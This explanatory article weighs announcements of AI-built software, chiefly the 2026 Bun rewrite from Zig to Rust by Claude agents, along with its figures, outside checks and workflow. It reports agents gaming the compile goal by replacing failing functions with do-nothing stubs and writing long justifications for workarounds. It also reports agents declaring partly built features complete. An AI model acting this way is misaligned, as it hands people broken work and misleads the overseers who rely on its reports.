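# How to judge announcements that AI completed a large software project, and whether a marketing rewrite can be told from an engineering result

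## What exactly does an announcement of an AI-built project claim?

Since January 2026, AI companies and their customers have announced web browsers, compilers and million-line rewrites that they say AI systems produced with little human labour. The project with the fullest public record is the May 2026 rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, the AI model that wrote the new code. Readers have asked whether these announcements report engineering or amount to publicity. That is hard to answer, partly because "AI built it" combines several claims, and partly because much of the vocabulary is unfamiliar to people outside software.

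### How an AI system builds software

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its provider usually charges by the token. A model alone can only write code, so a coding agent adds software that can run it. Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that this software gives the model a list of tools, such as one that executes commands on a computer. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there. An agent can therefore write a function, compile it, read the error message and try again, for days if someone pays for the tokens. Willison argues in *What is agentic engineering?* that a model's code is of limited value without the ability to run it.

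The software surrounding the model is called the harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) uses the equation Agent = Model + Harness, so the harness is everything except the model: the standing instructions, the tools, the rules for splitting work among many copies of the model, and the checks whose results go back to it. The vendor builds in some of this and users add the rest, which can take a great deal of work on a large project.

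Most of those checks are tests. A test suite is a collection of automatic checks that compare a program's behaviour with what its developers expect. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and fail unless it returns 1, 2, 3. Continuous integration (CI) servers build the program and run the tests on every change, largely to catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it.

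A project from early 2026 used all of this machinery. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built a CI pipeline with stricter enforcement. Then all 16 got stuck on the same bugs while compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini responded by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault lay outside the new compiler's files. If it broke, the harness could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

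### Ports and from-scratch builds

A port is a rewrite of existing software in another language that aims to keep its behaviour. Its developers start with a design, because the old source code already settles how the program is divided into parts and what data each part holds. They can also run the old version to find out what the program should do with a strange input. Usually they can reuse the old tests as well, provided the tests do not depend on the old language. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they applied to the Rust version too. However, users come to rely on undocumented quirks, and the port has to reproduce those as well.

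Agents building a program from scratch may have only a specification to work from. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude write ten standard Linux utilities from their documentation, and forbade the agents to inspect or run the originals. The documentation contradicted itself in places, and the original projects' tests sometimes required behaviour that no manual described. When the documents and tests could not settle a question, a human operator could run the original utility and decide, whereas agents porting the utility could have run it themselves.

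The two labels are less clear-cut than they sound, so it is more informative to ask what the agents had available when they started. Carlini's agents had no source code to start from and no internet access, but they could compare their results against GCC and use high-quality compiler test suites he had found for them. Browser projects can use public conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows web standards and which Willison has called "the cheat code" for building one with AI. The original programs may also have been in the models' training data. Shafique and colleagues concede that knowledge from training is difficult to track, though they saw no noticeable similarities between Claude's code and the originals.

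### Six claims in one headline

An invented headline about an invented company might read, "AI rewrites Halden's billing system in nine days for $40,000, without engineers. It runs twice as fast, and any company can now do the same." It contains six claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Words in the headline | Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| "rewrites Halden's billing system" | The product exists and works | A version outsiders can run; results on real workloads; tests the builder did not write |
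| "AI" | The AI did the work | Change history, prompts and logs; an account of who made the harness and the tests |
| "without engineers" | People did little | Hours for everyone involved, preparation and repairs included; a list of interventions |
| "in nine days for $40,000" | It took the stated time and money | Defined start and end points; token counts and prices; wages; abandoned attempts |
| "twice as fast" | It is better than what it replaced | Old and new versions on the same machine and workload, with equal tuning |
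| "any company can now do the same" | Other teams could do the same | Attempts by other teams on other software, failures included |

Real headlines can be nearly as dense. Goldman's (2026) article about a browser from the coding startup Cursor, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, had "no human help" in its headline, but it quoted the chief executive's verdict that the browser "kind of works". *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim about a regulated AI system, including claims that nobody puts in writing. The same approach suits announcements, because a screenshot can suggest that a product works without anyone saying so.

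The claim that software "works" can mean many things. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, proposed that a browser should at least compile and be able to display a trivial web page. Software that people depend on every day meets a far higher standard. Passing tests falls somewhere between, depending on the tests. Shafique and colleagues' version of make, a utility that builds other programs from their source code, passed every test the agents had written but at first could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps when they used it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and closing them took about another week. An agent's own statement that it has finished is weaker evidence than passing tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, documents how coding agents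 misreport their work, and Shafique and colleagues saw agents declare partly built features complete.

Whether an AI built a project depends on which work is counted. Claude wrote the 100,000 lines of Carlini's compiler, but most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests, environment and feedback that guided the agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studies how changes in the harness affect the quality of a coding agent. To credit the model in particular, one would want to see a different model try the same task in the same harness. Carlini made part of this comparison by giving the compiler task to earlier Claude models. He found that Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 then produced one that could. That is decent evidence that the model mattered, though the harness may also have changed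 between attempts.

How much human labour a project took is a separate question from who wrote the code, because a person can write none of it and still direct all the work. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) contrasts human-in-the-loop development, in which people define tasks, guide decisions, review changes and step in after failures, with autonomous development, in which they supply only high-level requirements. Many announced projects fall between the two. Sumner, for instance, spent most of the Bun port's 11 days watching the agents' output and having Claude change their instructions when something went wrong. Claims that a project was completed "without human intervention" are often accurate only for the hours when the agents were running, not for the weeks before and after.

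The time and money figures in an announcement are less solid than they look, because they depend on what is counted. The clock may start at the first prompt or when work on the harness began, and it may stop when the tests pass or when users get a release. Carlini's figure of just under $20,000 is the price of the tokens over two weeks and leaves out his own time. The figure for Bun, about $165,000, is what an outside customer would have paid; Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's employees do not pay for their tokens. Any claimed saving also depends on the cost of doing the job by hand, which is nearly always an estimate by someone on the project.

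A claim of improvement needs a fair comparison. If Halden's team tuned the new billing system for a month and left the old one alone, the tuning may explain the doubled speed. Projects built from scratch often replace nothing, so the natural comparison is with an established program of the same type. The new program can compare poorly. For example, Carlini reports that his compiler, with every optimisation switched on, produces slower code than GCC with every optimisation switched off.

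The remaining claim, that others could do the same, is usually the one readers care about. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One finished project is a single success, which is little evidence of how many similar attempts would fail. *Artifact Review and Badging*, which sets out the terms the computing society ACM applies to research papers, distinguishes three degrees of confirmation. A result is repeatable if the original researchers can get it again, reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original materials, and replicable if an independent group can get it with materials it developed itself. "Any company can now do the same" goes beyond even replicability, because other companies have different software, different staff and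 often much worse tests. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely expects similar migrations to succeed more often than not, given a highly motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the migration will go.

### How credit spreads from one claim to another

Suppose a sceptical reader downloads Halden's new billing system, runs a month of invoices through it and finds every total correct. She has checked the claim that the system exists and works, but she might naturally feel that she has confirmed the whole announcement, including its last clause.

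Some of that feeling is justified, and a little arithmetic shows how much. If the system did not work, there would be no success for other companies to repeat, so

P(others can do it) = P(it works) × P(others can do it, given that it works).

Suppose she began with 60% confidence that the system works and 20% confidence that other companies could manage the same, given that it works. Her confidence in the claim about other companies was then 12%. Her test raises the first factor to nearly 100%, which raises the product to about 20%. The test can't raise it further, because correct invoices are almost no evidence about the second factor. The totals would be right even if Halden's staff had spent ten years writing tests for the old system and the engineer who designed it had spent two months preparing instructions for the agents.

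People began generalising from the Bun port at once. On 14 May 2026, the day Sumner merged the new code, Willison (2026) posted a comment by the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto that Bun could now be "in probably any language they want in roughly a week or two". Hashimoto used Bun to argue that programming languages lock projects in less than they used to. He may well be right, but the evidence was one port between one pair of languages. Sumner's own account, in July, ends by generalising about engineers: "One engineer can do a lot more today than a year ago." The port shows this for one engineer, who had created Bun and worked for the company that makes the model.

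### Purpose and outcome

A marketing exercise is a project that someone undertakes or publicises to raise demand or regard for a product. An engineering result is a working product that meets a stated standard and that its makers reached by a method others can examine. Disputes over AI-built projects often treat the two as alternatives, but a project can be both or neither, because the first term describes a purpose and the second an outcome. Car makers, for example, set real lap times in races they enter to sell cars.

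Even hostile critics accept that an announcement can be marketing and still report a real engineering result. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and whose relations with Sumner had broken down, called the Bun rewrite a "stunt" and wrote that the announcement read almost as if a marketing department had a financial stake in it. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) also admits that he had not thought the technology was capable of it, "But he did it". Because Kelley had little wish to flatter anyone involved, his admission is stronger evidence than his accusation. He admits only that Sumner completed the port, and disputes much of the case that it made Bun better.

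The question about outcomes is far easier to make progress on than the one about intentions. Outsiders can inspect source code, change histories, test logs and bills if the company releases them, and two people who disagree about whether a program works can run it on the same input. Intentions leave less evidence. The engineer who starts a project, the manager who pays for it and the colleague who edits the announcement may each want something different from it, and an enthusiast and a salesman could publish the same post. Even if a memo came to light in which Anthropic's executives ordered the rewrite purely for publicity, Bun would still pass and fail the same tests.

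## What is on record about the Bun rewrite?

Most of what the public knows about the Bun rewrite comes from Jarred Sumner, who began writing Bun in April 2021. Sumner recalls starting by translating part of esbuild, a tool for processing JavaScript, line by line from the language Go into Zig, without AI. Bun grew into a rival to Node.js, the standard program for running JavaScript on servers, and it also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. By July 2026 it had over 22 million downloads a month.

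Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, so a crash in Bun can crash Claude Code. Sumner gave crashes and memory leaks, where a program fails to free memory it no longer needs, as his reason for leaving Zig. In Zig, the programmer decides when to free each piece of memory, while a JavaScript engine automatically frees the memory it manages. Bun has to combine the two, and mistakes in doing so had regularly caused bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind.

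Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take a small team a year, so the plan had been to stay with Zig and impose stricter coding rules. He didn't want to do that, so he decided to spend a week testing whether an unreleased Anthropic model could port the code to Rust. At first he did not expect it to work.

### Eleven days in May

Sumner dates the start of the port to 3 May 2026. The next day he added a guide to Bun's public repository for translating Zig files into Rust, and people soon noticed it. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a hostile blog post whose title abbreviates "rewrite it in Rust", quotes his 5 May reply to critics on the forum Hacker News: "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." He wanted to see how a working Rust version would perform, how hard it would be to make it pass Bun's tests, and whether the team could maintain it.

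Nine days later, on 14 May, Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun's main branch, which committed the project to Rust. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* says most of the trust and goodwill towards Bun was gone by then, but stops short of accusing him of lying, since the port had been an experiment and people can change their minds.

The test results make a change of mind plausible. When Sumner posted his comment, the Rust code did not compile. The CI servers began testing it around 8 May. Two days later, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, out of roughly 4,170, and a day and a half after that, every test passed on Linux. That settled his question about the tests, but his question about maintenance remained open because nobody can learn in nine days whether a team can maintain a million lines of new code. In July, Sumner replied that the Rust resembles the old Zig so closely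 that anyone who understood one will understand the other.

The build that he merged, number 54202, passed on all six platforms shortly after midnight on 14 May, California time. His chart of the CI results shows that at least three earlier builds had also passed on all six, but the four just before the merged one each had failures on at least five. Either late edits kept breaking things or some tests failed at random, and the chart doesn't show which. He also checked by hand that the tests were really running, and tried several commands on his own machine.

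Sumner writes that he was confident enough on 14 May to merge the rewrite and commit to it, but not yet to ship it to users. That caution was sensible, because on 15 May someone reported that the new code failed a check by Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust programs (operations to which the language gives no meaning). An automated account called robobun, which the Bun team uses to submit Claude's work, proposed a fix, and Claude reviewed it.

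### The announced figures

Sumner published his full account on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge. He opens by disclosing that he and others on the Bun team work for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. His job gives him a stake in how readers judge the result, and nobody without access to the model could have repeated the experiment in May.

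| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 535,496 lines | Bun's Zig code before the port, in 1,448 files, leaving out comments |
| 1,009,272 lines | Lines that the merge added to the repository |
| 11 days | 3 May to the merge on 14 May |
| 6,778 | Commits, or saved sets of changes, in that time |
| 6 | Platforms on which the whole test suite passed: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor |
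| 60,624 | Tests in the run on Debian Linux, making almost 1.39 million individual checks |
| 0 | Tests skipped or deleted |

The two line counts don't show that the port nearly doubled the size of Bun, because the first leaves out comments and the second includes everything the merge added. By July Sumner put the Rust code at about 780,000 lines. "Rewrote Bun" also needs a qualification, because the port replaced only the Zig code. About a fifth of Bun's own code was in C++, and Bun contains several large libraries that other people wrote in C or C++, among them JavaScriptCore, the engine that executes the JavaScript. Sumner says Bun will go on using C and C++ libraries.

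The zero in the last row also means less than it seems to. The Windows run in Sumner's table had 57,337 tests, about 3,300 fewer than the Debian run. Test suites often contain tests that apply to only one operating system, so the difference is no sign of cheating, but "none skipped" presumably means that the port removed no tests, not that every test ran on every platform. Sumner also lists 19 regressions that the port introduced despite passing all the tests, and that the team has since fixed.

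All these figures come from one person with a stake in the rewrite, but some are easier to check than others. Bun's repository is public, so anyone can download it, count the lines and read the commit dates. The only evidence outsiders have for the cost of about $165,000 is his token totals and the list prices.

Sumner also wrote that Claude Code had been running on the port since version 2.1.181, which Anthropic released on 17 June, and that its median start-up time on Linux had fallen from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Otherwise, he wrote, "barely anyone noticed". If that is true, it is decent evidence that the port is reliable, because Claude Code has many users and they would have complained about crashes. However, Claude Code doesn't use all of Bun, so this is evidence only about the parts it does use.

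### What outsiders found

On 19 July, in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) checked whether Claude Code contained the Rust version of Bun. He searched the program file on his Mac for readable text and found the label "Bun v1.4.0", when the latest stable release was 1.3.14. He also found the names of 563 source files ending in ".rs", the extension for Rust code. Compiled Rust programs usually contain such names so that error messages can show where something went wrong.

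The file names are better evidence than the version number. Willison first took the version number to mean that Anthropic was shipping a version of Bun that nobody else could get. He then added a correction saying that the Rust version was already available as a canary build, which lets people try the current development version early. The file names still show that the copy of Claude Code Anthropic had given him contained a Rust version of Bun, and anyone else with a copy could confirm this in a minute.

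Willison concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. He had looked at one Mac, but the inference is reasonable because companies normally send the same program to all their users. He established that Anthropic used the port in one of its own products before offering it to the public as a stable release, so it is hard to argue that the port was only a demonstration. His search of the file's text couldn't show how well the program worked or whether a person or a model wrote the Rust.

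Prisma, a company that makes database tools, runs customers' applications on Bun through its service Prisma Compute, which shuts each application down when nobody is using it. Prisma had run into two faults in the Zig version under real load, and it tested the Rust version for both.

The first fault was a memory leak. A public bug report included a script that repeatedly reads the same stored file into memory and tells Bun after each read to free everything it no longer needs. The script ran in a Linux container with 1 GiB of memory, with memory use above 900 MiB counted as a failure. In a follow-up to the report, the same script passed that threshold near the 96th read on the stable Zig version, and in a longer run memory use kept growing until the system killed the process. The Rust canary completed 4,096 reads and peaked at about 118 MiB.

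The Zig version's memory use grew by roughly 8 or 9 MiB with each read. At that rate, 4,096 reads would have taken more than 30 GiB. The difference between the versions is too large to be measurement noise, and others can repeat the test because the script and both build numbers are public.

But the test covers only one operation, and the two builds it compares differed in more than their language. Prisma had been fixing memory leaks in Bun's code, and the Bun team kept changing the program after the port. The result is therefore strong evidence that this leak is gone, but only weak evidence that Rust removed it. To support the claim about Rust, someone would have to find the change that stopped the leak.

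Prisma's other fault involved a connection pool, a set of open database connections that a program reuses instead of opening a new one for each query. When Prisma paused an idle application and later resumed it, the connections had died, but Bun's pool still counted them as live. New queries then waited forever for a free connection, with no error message. This happened reliably after a pause on the earlier versions, but the pool recovered on the Rust version.

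This result is harder to assess than the leak, because Prisma gives no script and no number of trials. It is also slightly puzzling, because Rust's compiler checks how a program uses memory and cannot detect that a database connection has died. A faithful port should have kept a fault of that sort. The fault may have come from a mistake in cleanup, which Rust does automatically, or someone may have fixed it separately. Prisma does not identify the cause. It claims only that the failure it kept hitting went away, and other failures of the pool may remain.

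Prisma chose both tests because the Zig version had failed them, so they could show whether the port fixed those failures but not whether it broke anything that had worked.

Prisma's next decision is more informative on that point, because it launched the public beta of Prisma Compute on the Rust canary before the Bun team had made a stable release of the port. The alternatives were to launch on a version with known faults or to maintain a private copy of Bun with its own repairs. A company that runs its customers' applications on a runtime will hear about new faults as well as old ones, and Prisma still maintained that the choice was right when it made the service generally available in August. Prisma has an interest in defending that choice, and customers expect some trouble from a public beta. Even so, it risked its own product on the port, which is stronger evidence than a favourable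 quotation.

Sumner's July post also quotes one of Prisma's engineers as saying that the rewrite handled the failures "perfectly". Prisma's own report has the same sentence, but it also includes limits on the claim about the pool, a warning that the unsafe parts of the code need auditing, and a conclusion that Prisma calls "deliberately modest".

### Waiting for version 1.4

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, checked the repository on 27 July and found that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, since version 1.3.14 on 12 May. It had last gone a calendar month without one in late 2022, when the gap was six weeks.

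Lockwood also counted pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting a decision. Robobun had 1,277 open on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. He estimated that running the automatic checks on all of them, one after another, would take 86 days, but the servers may be able to check several at once, and the team may not want to merge every proposal. The increase is more informative than the estimate, because it shows that Claude was producing changes much faster than the project was accepting or rejecting them.

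Lockwood cited this and the growing number of commits by Anthropic's staff to argue that nobody should treat the port as "done" on 14 May, or as done for $165,000. He acknowledged that the Bun team had never said it was. He was criticizing people, including one in his group chat, who had read Sumner's post and announced a new era.

Piirainen, a disappointed user who had moved all his development from Node.js to Bun, wrote *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* in mid-August. In it he lists the Bun team's public statements about the release date. On 24 June Sumner announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but it was not released that day. The team said on 7 August that one more pull request was holding up the release, on 13 August that the new version was compiling, on 15 August that it would be out on Monday, and on Monday that it would be out "tomorrow". It was not released then either. Users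 had begun to joke about "Jarred Standard Time".

By then the whole project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen compares this with 441 for React, a widely used library for building web pages. In the preceding month, robobun had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude". If agents both request and write the changes, it is reasonable to ask how much of the code any person has read.

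The release came on 20 August, 100 days after the previous stable version and 44 days after the date Sumner first announced. The team signed the announcement with first names only. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) describes over 2,900 fixed issues and a long list of new features, and mentions the change of language at the end of its opening paragraph.

That settled the most serious doubt, which was whether the team would ever be willing to recommend the port to everyone. The project took 11 days if counted from 3 May to the merge, and 109 days if counted to the stable release. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is the better starting point for estimating how soon a company could have a dependable replacement for its own software. Even that figure overstates the time the port needed, because the team also built new features during those months and released them with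 it.

The delay weakens one of Sumner's arguments. He had ruled out a rewrite by hand partly because the team would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for a year. The AI port avoided most of that pause, but users who stayed on stable releases went 100 days without a fix, while those who ran the canary build got fixes sooner.

The release did not make clear why so many pull requests are open. The backlog may be harmless, because an agent can produce proposals with little effort and the team can discard most of them. It may also be a worrying sign that faults are accumulating faster than people can review the repairs. The number of open requests fits both explanations. It would help to know how many requests the team merges, how many it rejects and how long the important ones wait, but neither Lockwood nor Piirainen gives these figures. The missed dates prove little about the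 quality of the code, though they are a good reason to discount the team's forecasts.

Lockwood added a postscript that makes Bun look better by comparison. Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser, two projects often mentioned alongside Bun, had received no commits for months, whereas Bun's problem was too many commits.

### Since the release

New versions have appeared regularly since August. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) reported fixes for 202 issues on 4 September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166 on 10 October. Version 1.4.5 was the latest by 26 November, when *Bun vs Node.js benchmark* (The Stack Sentinel, 2026) compared it with Node.js. The fix counts are hard to interpret because they mix old faults with any that the port introduced.

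Version 1.4.3 also added a second port, of Microsoft's typescript-go, which checks programs for type errors such as text where a number belongs. The team had changed its approach to testing since May. The new checker passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests, but Sumner writes that such tests are not enough for software this complex. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and compared the new checker's output with the original's. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code.

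Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for its customers, has also adopted the Rust version, and announced on 30 October that it was offering version 1.4.4. Allam (2026) explains in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that the company's own code in each container now runs on Bun too, instead of Node.js. The service saves the state of a waiting task, gives up the machine and restores the task later. A similar pause and resume had jammed Prisma's connection pool, so it is encouraging that a second company relies on Bun for this. However, Allam does not report a test of the pool itself, and he notes that the speed figures he quotes are Bun's own.

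エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log, records four things that broke when the developer moved two small projects from version 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. All four needed only small edits, and they included a missing web-server function and a configuration file that the old version had accepted but that now caused an error. The log also points to Bun's official list of incompatible changes. Porting mistakes are therefore harder to identify, because when a program stops working after the upgrade, the team may have intended the change that broke it.

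The same caution applies to security flaws. In October, two months after the first Rust release, Bun needed a fix for a serious flaw in its decoder for Brotli, a format for compressing data. The flaw was in a component that Bun shared with other software, so a Bun still written in Zig would probably have needed the same fix. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE* (2026) lists Node.js, several Python packages and the network program Envoy among the affected software, and the one demonstrated attack was on a build of Node.js.

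## How did the staged workflow produce the code, and how much was the model's doing?

Sumner broke the port into passes, each with its own instructions and checks, and ran them as about 50 "dynamic workflows", a feature of Claude Code. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that starts other instances of Claude, gives each a piece of the work and collects the results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one session can run tens to hundreds of instances in parallel.

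Sumner first decided to port everything at once, because a half-ported program needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig so that the team could still navigate the code, and he left making it more natural Rust for later.

### Planning

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the discussion up as a porting guide. The team deleted the guide from Bun's code just before the merge, but michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, recovered the guide and other planning files from the port's history. Much of the guide consists of lookup tables that give the Rust counterpart of each Zig type or idiom. It also has rules for hard cases. For example, a first draft did not have to compile, and an agent that could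 not translate something confidently had to leave a marked to-do comment instead of guessing.

Memory management needed a separate plan. A pointer in Zig holds the location of a piece of memory but doesn't record which part of the program must free it. A Rust programmer usually has to settle this when declaring the type, and the answer may depend on code in a distant file. Sumner therefore had a workflow examine every field of every struct (a group of related values), trace how the program used it, and propose a lifetime, meaning how long the memory stays valid and what owns it. Two reviewers challenged each proposal. The resulting table has 2,253 rows by michaellady's count, each with its evidence. Agents translating a file had instructions to use the table's answer even if their own guess differed, which kept dozens of agents from making incompatible choices.

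The three hours cover only the conversation. michaellady also found a 924-line plan and a 1,355-line file of claims about the Zig code that agents had checked by voting. Anthropic (2026) adds in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that Sumner had eight subagents review the rules for eight kinds of common failure, which he chose by intuition. Most of this work took machine time rather than Sumner's, but he had worked on Bun for five years when he chose what the subagents should look for. michaellady's analysis needs some caution because AI agents did much of the research and he had to withdraw one of his main criticisms, but anyone can check his counts against the files.

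Before translating all 1,448 Zig files, Sumner ran a trial on three. One agent translated them by following the guide, another translated them "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third compared the two versions and wrote new rules where the guide fell short. Anthropic reports that the trial exposed two critical problems but does not name them. Almost no work was lost on three files, but in the full run agents would have repeated the problems across the whole program.

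### One implementer, two reviewers and a fixer

Most passes used teams of four Claude instances. In each team, an implementer made a change, two adversarial reviewers looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fixer applied their corrections. No instance both wrote and reviewed code.

Reviewers received the code change but none of the implementer's reasoning. Sumner says this is because whoever writes code wants to see it merged, and Claude is like people in this respect. There is also a more mechanical reason to expect withholding the reasoning to help. A model's output depends on the text it is given, so a reviewer that starts with a page of arguments for the code will probably be readier to accept it. During translation, reviewers also had to compare the Rust with the original Zig, because a change can look sensible and still behave differently from the old program.

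One of the bugs they caught was in code that starts other programs on Windows. Bun communicates with such a program through a pipe, and it relies on a C library called libuv to close the pipe afterwards. The Rust code did the following:

1. It held the pipe's memory in a Box, a Rust type that owns a piece of memory and frees it automatically when the Box goes out of scope.
2. It asked libuv to close the pipe. libuv does not do this immediately. It keeps the memory's address, finishes the job a moment later, and then calls a function in Bun that frees the memory.
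3. The block of code ended, so the Box went out of scope and Rust freed the memory while libuv was still holding its address.
4. libuv then used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe, and the function it called freed the same memory a second time.

Either mistake can crash a program or corrupt its data. The fix replaced `pipe.close(...)` with `Box::leak(pipe).close(...)`, which makes Rust give up ownership of the memory so that only the function that libuv calls frees it.

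The Rust compiler had accepted the faulty version because it can't check what a C library does with an address. The bug came from Rust's automatic cleanup, which had attracted Sumner to the language. Unlike Zig, Rust automatically frees what a variable owns when it goes out of scope, so a line-by-line translation can turn harmless Zig into a memory error in Rust. A reviewer had to know how libuv behaves to catch this.

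This is good evidence that the reviews sometimes found serious bugs, but weak evidence of how often, because Sumner picked the example from "many" and gives no count of the bugs that reviewers caught or missed. It is also unclear how much review the first draft received. Sumner writes that two reviewers checked every line before an agent committed it, but michaellady read the scripts for that pass and found only one reviewer. The scripts for later passes did use two, plus a third agent to settle disagreements. The third agent had to treat a reported bug as unconfirmed unless it could verify the bug against the Zig code, which avoids work on false reports but risks dismissing real bugs.

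All the reviewers were also instances of Claude. Separate contexts remove the influence of the implementer's arguments, but they don't correct factual errors that all the instances share.

### From a draft to a working program

The full translation went wrong after about two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the repository, and one ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another restored the stashed changes, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Each command is reasonable for a programmer working alone, but here it affected all the agents' unfinished files.

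Bun's repository is so large that giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid every git command except one that committed a specific file. He also banned slow commands, including cargo, Rust's build tool. The work then went smoothly but too slowly, so he divided it among four copies of the repository with 16 agents in each, 64 in all. michaellady found that edits could still be silently lost, because when two agents had changed the same lines, the scripts kept the version of whichever agent was merging. He did not show that this had happened.

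Sumner's hourly chart shows that agents committed about 758,000 new lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May. "Absolutely none of it worked yet", he writes, and the other ten days went mostly on getting it to work.

The next pass was to make the code compile. Bun's Zig code had compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, which Rust compiles separately, to make builds faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and Bun's parts often did. He had tried to untangle them in Zig just before the port but hadn't fully succeeded. One workflow decided where to put the code that caused these circular dependencies and another moved it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors.

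The errors then served as a work queue. The compiler wrote them to a file, and a script divided them among 16 teams of four instances, with one fixing errors, two reviewing and one applying corrections. Half of the 64 instances were therefore reviewers. The compiler ran only at the start of each round, so that the agents would not interfere with each other. Gergely notes that much of this ran from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while the human team was partly asleep.

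An agent given the goal of reducing an error count can do so without fixing anything. Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and Claude began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do nothing. It also wrote long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner was reading the agents' output himself and found the length of the comments suspicious. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

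At least one placeholder survived anyway. Bun keeps a list of long filenames that grows in blocks, and the port set the block size to 64, where the Zig code had used 2,048 or more. A comment in the code promised that a later pass would supply the real value, but none did. The list's limit fell from 8.4 million filenames to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded, and this became one of the 19 known regressions.

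Once the code compiled, Sumner tried to get Bun to print its version number. The compiled parts failed to link into one program, and once they did link, Bun crashed on startup. A workflow then went through Bun's commands one by one, saved the details of each crash and assigned an agent to fix it.

The local tests came next, in batches of about 100 files. Several of Bun's tests strain the machine by opening as many network connections as it allows, writing gigabytes to disk or starting about 10,000 processes. Asking agents to be careful was not enough, so Sumner used a Linux feature that caps the memory and processor time a process can use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. He had also forgotten to raise the server's limit on disk operations, so one slow text search could freeze every agent for minutes.

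When the tests moved to the CI servers, a workflow for each platform repeatedly collected and fixed the failures. All the tests passed on Linux almost a day before they did on Windows. Other workflows removed duplicated code and reduced the number of unsafe blocks, which are parts of a Rust program where the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure that memory is used correctly.

One of these late passes looked for a subtle error that the style of translation had made likely. Rust lets the compiler assume that certain references are exclusive, meaning that nothing else can change the value they point to. The compiler may then read the value once and reuse its copy. But Bun often calls a user's JavaScript, which can call back into Bun and change the same value. In one function, a loop that should have waited for a condition to become true checked it once and then repeated forever. Agents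 listed 277 suspicious places, reviewers narrowed them to 73, and agents then read the compiled machine code and confirmed 23. michaellady concludes that the team fixed 22 of these and missed one. This pass counts in the workflow's favor, but the earlier reviewers had missed all 23 errors.

### Who did what

| Part of the work | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and design | Chose Rust, a complete port and a close translation | Discussed the options |
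| Rules | Three hours of discussion; eight kinds of failure to look for; a read-through | Wrote the guide and the table of lifetimes |
| Tests | The Bun team's existing suite | – |
| Process | Chose the order of passes; noticed false starts; had the instructions changed | Wrote and edited the workflow scripts |
| Code | Sampled it, comparing Rust with Zig | Wrote, reviewed and repaired nearly all of it |
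| Merge | Checked that the tests ran, tried some commands, decided | – |

The tests have only one row, but they deserve more credit than that. Willison calls it "a crucial enabling factor" that the tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig.

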